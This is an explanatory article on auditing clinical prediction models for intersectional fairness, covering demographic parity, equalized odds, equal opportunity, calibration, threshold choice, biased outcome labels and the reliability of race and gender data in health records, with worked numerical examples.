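# Intersectional demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity in audits of clinical prediction models

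## Clinical risk predictions, error rates and three fairness measures

An intersectional fairness audit of a clinical prediction model checks whether the model works as well for patients who share a combination of characteristics, such as Black women, as it does for everyone else. Most fairness checks in medicine look at one characteristic at a time, comparing women with men and then Black patients with White patients. Such a check can find no disparity even when the model misses far more disease in patients with one combination of race and gender. Auditors often report demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, all of which are calculated from counts of right and wrong predictions.

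### From a risk to a flag

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses, to estimate the probability of a health outcome. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) separates diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of an outcome over some future period. QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, is prognostic. The counting below works the same way for ordinary regressions and machine learning models.

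A predicted risk, such as 0.27, affects a patient only when someone acts on it. According to *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, clinics typically use these scores to rank patients and to guide preventive therapy, screening and care management. For a yes-or-no decision, someone has to choose a cutoff, called the decision threshold, and the model flags every patient whose risk is above it.

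Take ten invented patients and a threshold of 0.25.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Flag | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | yes | yes | true positive |
| 2 | 0.48 | yes | yes | true positive |
| 3 | 0.41 | yes | no | false positive |
| 4 | 0.33 | yes | yes | true positive |
| 5 | 0.27 | yes | no | false positive |
| 6 | 0.22 | no | yes | false negative |
| 7 | 0.15 | no | no | true negative |
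| 8 | 0.11 | no | no | true negative |
| 9 | 0.08 | no | no | true negative |
| 10 | 0.04 | no | no | true negative |

Counting the last column gives the confusion matrix, a two-by-two table of flags against outcomes.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 3 true positives (TP) | 2 false positives (FP) |
| No flag | 1 false negative (FN) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

Everything else is division:

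- Selection rate, the share of all patients whom the model flags: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 5/10 = 0.50
- True positive rate (TPR), the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75
- False positive rate (FPR), the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 2/6 = 0.33
- Base rate, the share of patients who have the disease: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 4/10 = 0.40

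Doctors call the TPR "sensitivity" and one minus the FPR "specificity". The TPR's denominator is the four sick patients, so one more missed case would lower it from 0.75 to 0.50, however many healthy people the data also contain.

Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these rates. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021) give the standard example in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. If 1% of patients have a disease, a test that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who has the disease.

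The rates also change with the threshold. Raising it to 0.40 in the example lowers the TPR to 0.50 and the FPR to 0.17. Lowering it to 0.10 lets the model catch all four sick patients, but it also flags four of the six healthy ones. The choice of threshold depends on which errors do more harm. Fletcher and colleagues contrast strep throat, where doctors may accept many false alarms to catch every case, with HIV testing, where a clinic may accept some missed cases to avoid false positives, which can bring stigma and distress. A TPR therefore describes a model at a particular threshold, and a fairness result based on it is only as sensible as that threshold. Matos and colleagues criticize much of the literature because researchers may set the threshold without a clinical reason.

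### Three measures for two groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, because of which patients should not be treated unfairly. Here the attribute A divides patients into two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. The variable Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome, and Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient.

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

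Equal opportunity asks for equal TPRs, so it looks only at patients who have the outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds asks for equal TPRs and equal FPRs together:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Real data almost never satisfy an exact equality, so auditors report the size of the gap. If a model flags 75% of sick women and 85% of sick men, the equal opportunity difference is 0.10. If it also flags 20% of healthy women and 35% of healthy men, the FPR gap is 0.15. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, so it is also 0.15. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, a clinical study that compares male and female participants, uses this definition. Some other sources report the two gaps separately or combine them in another way. Matos and colleagues, who catalogued 63 fairness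 metrics, advise against reporting equalized odds as a single number because merging two kinds of error makes it hard to interpret. In the example, a reader could not tell from 0.15 alone whether the larger gap was in missed disease or false alarms, but could if the audit added a line giving both gaps.

Demographic parity is the oldest of the three measures in computer science. Its best-known formal statement is in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which calls it statistical parity. Two groups have parity "up to bias ε" if the statistical distance between their outcomes is at most ε. For a yes-or-no flag, that distance is the difference between the two selection rates, which auditors now report as the demographic parity difference. *Fairness Through Awareness* also argues that parity is not enough. In one of its examples, an organization meets the quota for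 a group by picking its unqualified members, perhaps to justify discrimination later. Another example is directly relevant to intersectional audits because it shows that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. An advertiser could show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups while choosing very different people within each.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) also criticized demographic parity because a perfectly accurate model can fail it. If 10% of one group and 5% of another have a disease, a perfect model flags 10% and 5%, which violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which compares groups only among people with the same true outcome, so a perfect model always passes. They also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker version for cases where one outcome is "advantaged". In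 their running example, people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, regardless of group.

In medicine, the predicted outcome is often a disease rather than an advantage, but being flagged may lead to a scan or treatment. Equal opportunity therefore means that sick patients have the same chance of being flagged whichever group they belong to. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes equal opportunity as identical sensitivity across groups, and equalized odds as identical sensitivity and specificity.

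Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced the mathematics of these measures to researchers who studied school and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Richard Darlington briefly described a criterion recognizable as demographic parity in 1971, Nancy Cole proposed equal TPRs in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds in 1976. The work then largely stopped. Cole later called its results "ultimately disappointing" because it had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair, a question of values that better formulas did not settle.

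Hardt and colleagues call these measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the prediction, the true outcome and the protected attribute. An auditor can therefore compute them without examining the inside of the model, but cannot use them to determine why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal explanations can produce identical values. They also set sampling error aside because, with two reasonably balanced groups, only a few probabilities are needed and ordinary data are enough to estimate them well. That is a fair assumption for two large groups, but crossing five racial categories with two genders and four age bands gives 40 groups, each with its own confusion matrix, and some may contain very few sick patients.

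### What a single-axis audit can hide

The case for looking at combinations of characteristics such as race and sex came from employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined how US courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system under which the last people hired were the first to be laid off. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a recession layoff. The court held that there was no past sex discrimination for the system to perpetuate, because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company, and refused to let them combine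 the two grounds. Crenshaw called this approach the "single-axis framework" because it protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of white women or Black men, and she used the term "intersectionality" for what it leaves out.

The same article describes a second case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, which illustrates a common problem in subgroup analysis. The court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black workers, so she could use statistics on Black women only. There were so few of them that, as the court noted, promoting two more would have brought their share of supervisory posts to the expected level. The court declined to infer discrimination from that. The narrow comparison that matched her complaint included too few people to prove anything.

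Crenshaw's argument is about power and history as well as counting. In *Differential Fairness*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), who built a fairness measure for combined groups, broadly accept the criticism that equalizing rates puts too little weight on structural oppression, but defend parity as a starting point. An audit draws on the narrower part of Crenshaw's claim, that averages by race and averages by gender can both miss what happens to Black women.

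This example has 100 sick patients in each of four intersectional groups, each made up of patients who share a combination of protected attributes. Each cell shows how many of those 100 patients the model flags.

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 140 of 200 (0.70) |
| White | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 140 of 200 (0.70) |
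| Both races | 140 of 200 (0.70) | 140 of 200 (0.70) | 280 of 400 (0.70) |

In single-axis audits, the TPR is 0.70 for both Black and White patients and 0.70 for both women and men, so the equal opportunity difference is zero by race and by gender. Across the four groups defined by race and gender, however, the TPR ranges from 0.60 to 0.80, a difference of 0.20. The model misses 40 of 100 sick Black women and 20 of 100 sick Black men.

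This is because every single-axis TPR is an average of intersectional TPRs, weighted by the number of sick patients in each group. Here the deviations cancel exactly, which would rarely happen in real data. Unequal group sizes can hide a problem even without cancelling. Suppose the model flagged 12 of 20 sick Black women and 144 of 180 sick Black men. The TPRs are still 0.60 and 0.80, but the TPR for Black patients is now 156/200, or 0.78, and the lower TPR for Black women barely affects it.

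When an auditor computes both from the same patients, a single-axis gap can understate the intersectional gap but never exceed it, because each single-axis rate is an average of intersectional rates and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) prove a matching result for measures that compare groups by ratios. They show that a model that meets the standard for every combination of attributes also meets it for each attribute alone. Kearns and colleagues have studied the problem of hidden subgroups for far larger collections of groups.

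The three measures can react very differently when healthy patients are added to the example. If each of the four groups also has 900 healthy patients and the model flags 90 of them, the FPR is 0.10 in every group. The equalized odds difference stays at 0.20 because the TPR gap is larger than the FPR gap. The selection rate is 150/1,000 for Black women and White men and 170/1,000 for Black men and White women, so the demographic parity difference is only 0.02. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so a serious gap in detection has little effect on the selection rates. An auditor who computed only selection rates, even for all four groups, could easily approve this model.

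Such patterns also occur in real systems. Morina and colleagues cite Buolamwini and Gebru's work on commercial software that predicted gender from photographs of faces, where accuracy was more than 30% lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

### What an audit is

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance" to rules, specifications and procedures. By this definition, a table of group rates without a standard to compare them with is not an audit. In health care, Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, use the word for a structured assessment against criteria that include bias, accuracy and compliance with regulation.

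What auditors can examine depends on their relationship to the organization that built the model. External auditors, as Raji and colleagues describe them, usually see only the model's outputs, and usually after the system is already in use. Internal auditors can examine training data and earlier versions and can argue against a launch, but they work for the organization whose product they are judging. A hospital checking a model it has bought is between the two, because it has its own patients' outcomes but often lacks the vendor's training data. Raji and colleagues propose fixed stages for internal audits, each with a written record: scoping, mapping the system and the people involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. They call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and recommend it for that reason, since people are more likely to accept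 an uncomfortable finding when the auditors settled the method beforehand.

For an intersectional audit of a clinical prediction model, the work falls into these steps:

1. Choose the measure that fits the decision the flag will trigger.
2. Form the intersectional groups and prepare the test data.
3. Fill in a confusion matrix for each group and compute the rates and gaps.
4. Judge how much of each gap could be chance.
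5. Work out whether the gap comes from the model, from the data or from real differences between the patients.
6. Report the result against a standard that the auditors set in advance.
7. Repair the model or restrict its use, and then measure again.

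## Choosing the measure that fits the clinical decision

The fairness measure should match what happens to flagged patients, who may be offered a place in a diabetes prevention class or started on a drug with side effects. The demographic parity difference compares how often each group is flagged, so it detects unequal access to an intervention. The equal opportunity difference detects differences between groups in missed disease, and the FPR gap, the other half of equalized odds, detects differences in needless follow-up, such as scans for people without the disease.

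Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, predicted which patients at a Los Angeles hospital would screen positive for postpartum depression. The known harm is underdiagnosis, especially among women from racial and ethnic minorities, so they compared false-negative rates (one minus the TPR). Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024), in *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, predicted five-year survival after bladder removal. They considered true and false positives equally important and chose equalized odds.

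Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) gave a more formal argument for equalized odds in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. Suppose that every missed case harms a patient by the same amount and every false alarm by another fixed amount. Equal TPRs then mean that sick patients in every group suffer the same average harm, and equal FPRs mean the same for healthy patients. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument leaves out limited capacity, differences in how well treatment works, and biased outcome records. Most of the later criticism of error-rate measures concerns those omissions.

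### How base rates change the result

In a hypothetical example, a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in two groups of 1,000 patients each, but the disease is twice as common in group B as in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Sick patients flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 170/1,000 = 0.17 | 240/1,000 = 0.24 |
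| Share of flags that are correct | 80/170 = 0.47 | 160/240 = 0.67 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, and demographic parity fails by 0.07. The general formula is:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

When two groups share a TPR and an FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates, here 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. A clinic could restore parity by ignoring 70 of group B's flags, but if it chose them at random, about 47 of them would belong to sick patients.

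A demographic parity difference can still be informative when base rates differ. Wong and colleagues used it to check whether their models reproduced the known higher rates of depression among minority patients. A difference near zero would have suggested that the models missed this disparity.

The last row of the table is the positive predictive value. A doctor who acts on a flag is right two times in three in group B and less than half the time in group A, although both groups have the same error rates.

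### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed outcome rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. Calibration by group requires this in each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model calibrated by group can also have balanced errors only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. They define errors as balanced when sick patients have the same average predicted risk in every group and healthy patients also have the same average predicted risk in every group.

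A little algebra shows why. Let π be a group's base rate, x the average predicted risk of its sick patients and y that of its healthy patients. In a calibrated model the average prediction for the whole group equals π, so:

π = πx + (1 − π)y, which gives y / (1 − x) = π / (1 − π)

If two groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version of this result for conditions that hold only approximately.

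The same conflict appears once a clinic applies a threshold. Suppose every patient has a true risk of either 5% or 30%, the model predicts it correctly, and the clinic flags everyone above 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 800 (40 sick) | 400 (20 sick) |
| Patients at 30% risk, all flagged | 200 (60 sick) | 600 (180 sick) |
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 60/100 = 0.60 | 180/200 = 0.90 |
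| FPR | 140/900 = 0.16 | 420/800 = 0.53 |

The model is perfectly calibrated and patients with the same risk get the same treatment, yet the equal opportunity difference is 0.30.

The two tables have the same base rates, but group B's is higher for different reasons. In the first table, sick patients have the same mix of characteristics in both groups, and group B has more sick patients. In the second, patients with the same characteristics have the same risk, but group B has more patients with high-risk characteristics. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six such patterns in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even the best possible model was guaranteed equal error rates only in the first table's pattern, and only if it did not use group membership as a predictor.

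### Choosing the threshold

In the second table, the TPR gap of 0.30 exists only for thresholds between 5% and 30%. At a threshold of 3% the model flags everyone and both gaps are zero. An auditor should therefore use the threshold that the clinic uses, and check where it came from. Decision analysis gives a formula for the best threshold t:

t / (1 − t) = harm of one false positive / benefit of one true positive

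A threshold of 20% implies that the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of four needless ones. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 1.5% for lung cancer scans, taken from British and American screening programmes. At that threshold, the benefit of one correct scan equals the harm of about 66 needless ones.

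Some fairness studies avoid thresholds by reporting each group's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient in the group above a random healthy one. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* criticizes this because clinics usually apply one cutoff to everybody. A model could rank Black women perfectly among themselves but score them all so low that few cross the cutoff. If doctors see the risk and no cutoff exists, auditors can still check calibration by group because, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out, calibration is a property of the score itself.

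### When the record misses disease

All of these calculations except the selection rate require knowing who was sick, but auditors usually know only who has a diagnosis. In this invented example, doctors have diagnosed 90 of 100 sick men but only 60 of 100 sick women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 72 | 48 |
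| Undiagnosed and flagged | 2 | 8 |
| TPR against the record | 72/90 = 0.80 | 48/60 = 0.80 |
| TPR against the disease | 74/100 = 0.74 | 56/100 = 0.56 |

The audit would report an equal opportunity difference of zero when the true difference is 0.18. It would also count the eight undiagnosed women the model correctly flagged as false positives. Good calibration does not rule out this problem, because a model can match the recorded rate in each group and still underestimate the true risk for women.

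*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a common way for such records to arise. Developers often define an outcome by a laboratory test and count untested patients as healthy, as in many sepsis models. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, that group's records contain more missed cases. A model trained on those records may then underestimate the group's risk, and doctors who follow the model will keep testing that group too little. Chang and colleagues found that undertesting creates no performance gap if the groups have the same characteristics and the same link between characteristics and disease, but they consider that unlikely in practice.

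Two experiments deliberately corrupted data to measure the damage. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained models on medical images. The underdiagnosed group lost more accuracy when the groups were easier to tell apart in the images. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few patients from the disadvantaged group, mainly by lowering that group's TPR. Both experiments tested models against correct labels, which hospitals seldom have.

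The best remedy for a biased outcome label is a better measure of the outcome. Wong and colleagues note that earlier models of postpartum depression, which learned from diagnosis codes and prescriptions, predicted higher risk for White women than for Black women, probably because Black women had less access to diagnosis and treatment. Their own models used questionnaire results from a hospital that screens every patient after a live birth. These models flagged minority patients more often than White patients and missed fewer of them. Questionnaires are also biased, since some studies found that low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses, but lowering a questionnaire's cutoff is easier than reconstructing diagnoses that were never made.

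Software cannot reliably determine whether label errors explain a gap. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, includes a test for label errors, but in some simulations it attributed a gap to the labels when the model was the cause. Its developers advise reading the output as a ranking of possible explanations. Separately, treatment can change the recorded outcomes.

### The case for putting calibration and benefit first

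Even with perfect records, equalizing error rates can harm patients. In the table with two risk levels, a clinic could equalize the TPRs at 0.60 by withholding flags from 200 of group B's high-risk patients, 60 of them sick, but this would help nobody in group A. The clinic could instead equalize the TPRs at 0.90 by also flagging 600 of group A's low-risk patients, which would catch 30 more sick people but treat 570 healthy people needlessly.

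Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. For N patients and a threshold t it is:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

At the 20% threshold, the first change lowers group B's net benefit from 0.075 to 0.050. The second lowers group A's from 0.025 to −0.088, which is worse than treating nobody.

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens with real data, using insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. The models predicted the risk of heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. The team evaluated them at 7.5% and 20%, the risk thresholds in US guidelines on cholesterol-lowering statins. They compared ordinary training on everyone together with alternatives that included separate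 models for each group, methods that focused on the worst-served group, and a penalty for violating equalized odds across ten groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex.

As the penalty grew stronger, differences in TPR and FPR shrank towards zero, but AUC fell steadily for every racial and ethnic group. Under a strong penalty, predictions clustered around the average risk and net benefit dropped for every group. A mild penalty did little damage and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had slightly overestimated risk. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for miscalibration recovered most of the lost net benefit but also restored the differences in error rates. After that adjustment, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. The team concluded that fairness assessments based on equalized odds are "likely to be misleading" in health care.

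That conclusion depends on the study's untested assumptions that recorded outcomes were equally accurate in every group and that statins were available to everyone above the threshold. About 82% of patients started a statin, died or left their insurance plan before the ten years ended and before any recorded event, so the results rely heavily on statistical weights to compensate for their incomplete follow-up.

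Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) covered more outcomes in an earlier study, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, including deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They trained models on 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, and applied six kinds of fairness penalty at ten strengths each. Performance within groups fell almost everywhere. In one exception, a demographic parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in a readmission model. In another case, a strong equal opportunity penalty slightly widened the gap it was meant to narrow.

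Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues make a related objection, that strict equality often means "levelling down" the better-served group. They adapted net benefit so that it can compare groups:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ/N) × (TP − FP × t / (1 − t))

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, and the term 1 − π accounts for the fact that a group with more disease starts out worse off. The researchers applied the measure to a diabetes model for 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. With no prevention programme, the white group scored 9,801 per 10,000 and the Asian group 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised both scores and narrowed the gap by 48. The researchers also tried enrolling a random 5% of people, which in expectation satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. This narrowed the gap by 25 but left both groups worse off than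 with no programme.

### Error rates as a diagnosis

These results count against training a model to equalize error rates. They are a much weaker reason not to measure error rates, because a calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose a model has so little relevant information about Black women that it assigns each of them the group's average risk of 10%. Its predictions for them are calibrated, but at a 20% threshold it flags none of them and misses every case. A table of TPRs would show this failure.

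Milder versions occur in practice. In the readmission model from the Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah study, before any penalty, calibration errors were small in every racial and ethnic group, but the AUC was 0.78 for Asian patients and 0.66 for Black patients. Calibration does not capture such differences, a limitation also acknowledged in the statin study.

A TPR gap is therefore a reason to investigate. It may come from differences in base rates alone, in which case equalizing TPRs would do harm. It may also come from poor predictions for one group, which better data might improve. Pfohl and colleagues took this position in 2025 and recommended that auditors keep comparing groups but add comparisons that control for differences between the patients.

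### From the decision to the measure

| What the flag or score leads to | Measure to put first | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A place in a service with limited capacity | Demographic parity difference | Base rates and TPRs |
| A cheap, safe test for a serious disease | Equal opportunity difference | FPRs |
| A test or treatment that can itself do harm | TPR gap and FPR gap, separately | Net benefit |
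| Treatment above a guideline's risk threshold | Calibration near the threshold | Net benefit, TPR gap and FPR gap |
| A risk shown to a doctor, with no cutoff | Calibration in each group | AUC in each group |
| Any decision, if the record misses disease in one group | Selection rates, while the auditor looks for a better outcome | Testing rates by group |

Limited capacity is a special case because offering more places to one group leaves fewer for others. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped lung scans at 3% of the population, choosing thresholds that favoured the most deprived fifth improved that group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the whole population's score by at most 0.8 per 10,000. No fairness measure can determine whether this trade-off is acceptable, so the health service has to decide.

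Combining attributes usually widens the range of base rates. In the statin data, ten-year risk was 10.5% for women and 12.0% for men, and it ranged from 8.3% for Asian patients to 13.6% for Black patients. When race and sex were combined, it ranged from 7.9% for Asian women to 15.0% for Black men. If a model had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 in every group, its demographic parity difference would be about 0.01 by sex, 0.04 by race and 0.05 for the combined groups. As with TPRs, combining attributes cannot shrink the widest gap, but some combined groups can differ less than the larger groups they belong to. Black and White patients differed by 2.6 percentage points, while Black women and White men differed by only 0.9. Which sex has the higher rate can also vary by race. In the bladder cancer data, men died more often than women among White, Black and Hispanic patients, but among Asian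 patients 71% of women died and 68% of men. There were only 48 Asian women, and two fewer deaths among them would have reversed that result.

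## Forming the groups and preparing the test data

To compare Black women with White men, an auditor has to know which patients belong to each group. This information usually comes from the electronic health record, where race and gender are often missing and sometimes wrong.

### How race, sex and gender reach the record

*Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* describes a teaching hospital in New York State where a registration clerk asks patients for these details and types in the answers. An answer is recorded only if the clerk remembers to ask and feels comfortable asking, and the patient is willing and able to answer, so blanks are unlikely to be random. Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom mention distress, language barriers and a lack of staff to help as likely causes in *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*.

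Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the health records, including 17.7% of those for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. When the health record gave a race, it differed from the census data 8.0% of the time. The practices' forms probably explain some of these mismatches, since about 125,000 people had several races in the census data but only one in the health record, and 86% of them attended large practices that had no multiracial patients on file. The census data are an imperfect standard too, as about 5% of people had different answers in two Census Bureau sources from roughly the same years.

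Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents at three Michigan health systems for their children's race and ethnicity. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. But among children whose parents called them Black, only 71% to 91% had records that matched. When a record listed a child as "Other", the parent agreed only 24% to 36% of the time. Freed and colleagues warn that staff who dislike asking may enter their own guess, and that longer lists of categories leave more room for error.

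A short list of broad groups can hide differences within each group. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined 418,000 emergency department visits by patients from 26 detailed groups. The accuracy of risk scores often varied more within a broad category such as "Asian" than between the broad categories.

Records of sex and gender are also inconsistent. Of 41 record systems in the survey *Sex, sexual orientation, and gender identity data collection*, 22 had a separate field for sex assigned at birth and 25 collected gender identity. In British primary care, gender identity is recorded for 0.11% of people aged 16 and over, according to *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*. Most audits "by gender" therefore use whichever binary field the hospital has, which usually doesn't identify transgender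 patients. Auditors should state which field they used.

### What wrong labels do to error rates

*Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which health records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. Suppose records are this accurate for a group in which the model's TPR is 0.50, compared with 0.80 for everyone else, so the true gap is 0.30. The table shows what an auditor would find among 1,000 sick patients.

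| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients who belong to the group | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled correctly | 142 | 14 |
| Outsiders labelled as members | 10 | 12 |
| Group's TPR according to the record | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Everyone else's TPR according to the record | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Measured gap | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The small group's measured gap shrinks by almost half because nearly half of the patients labeled as members do not belong to it. The error rate among the 980 outsiders is only 1.2%, but that adds about 12 patients to a group with just 20 true members. Crossing attributes increases the mislabeling. If three fields are each correct for 90% of patients, and the errors are independent, only 73% of patients end up in the right combined group.

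The calculation assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's mistakes. If they are related, the measured gap can move in either direction. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 sick Black women, and race is blank for 20 of the 40 it misses, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor. The audit would then report a TPR of 60/80, or 0.75, instead of 0.60. Ouyang and colleagues found a large distortion of this sort in disease rates. According to the health records, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders than among White patients. With race taken from the census data, the difference was 5.5 points.

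An auditor should keep patients with no recorded race as a separate group instead of deleting them. This will show whether the model misses more disease among them than among other patients, although it will not reveal their race.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

When race is missing, US analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood:

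P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Suppose 0.10% of Black people and 0.02% of White people have a certain surname, and a neighborhood is 30% Black and 70% White. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighborhood gives 0.030% and 0.014%, so the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.030/0.044, or 0.68.

BISG assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census BISG relies on undercounts minorities and omits many of their rarer surnames. *STRATA* (2025), which describes a rival method for fair-lending checks, cites evidence that BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as White.

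Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, worked out what such errors do to fairness measures. They advise against assigning each patient to the most likely race. Instead, each patient counts towards every group in proportion to the probabilities, so the patient above adds 0.68 of a person to the Black group. The false negative rate (FNR, one minus the TPR) for a group is then the sum of the probabilities for missed sick patients, divided by the sum for all sick patients. In large samples its bias is:

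bias = [m(1 − w)e₁ − w(1 − m)e₂] / s

Here m is the model's overall FNR, w is the weighted estimate for the group and s is the group's true share of sick patients. The term e₁ is the average error in the probabilities among the sick patients the model missed, and e₂ is the average error among those it caught.

When m = 0.25, w = 0.30 and s = 0.10, the true FNR depends on the direction of the errors in the probabilities. If the probabilities are 2 percentage points too high for both missed and caught patients, the errors nearly cancel and the true FNR is 0.31. If they are 2 points too low for missed patients and 2 points too high for caught ones, the true FNR is 0.38. The auditor cannot observe e₁ or e₂, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting how much the result changes.

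They tried this on a model that predicts osteoporosis diagnoses among women on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. When they assumed that errors in the race estimates were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in FPR between racial groups persisted even when the race estimates were poor. When they assumed a perfect correlation and a 20% error in group sizes, the plausible ranges for all four groups overlapped. In their simulations, chance variation from small samples usually mattered more than this bias, but adding more patients reduces only the chance variation.

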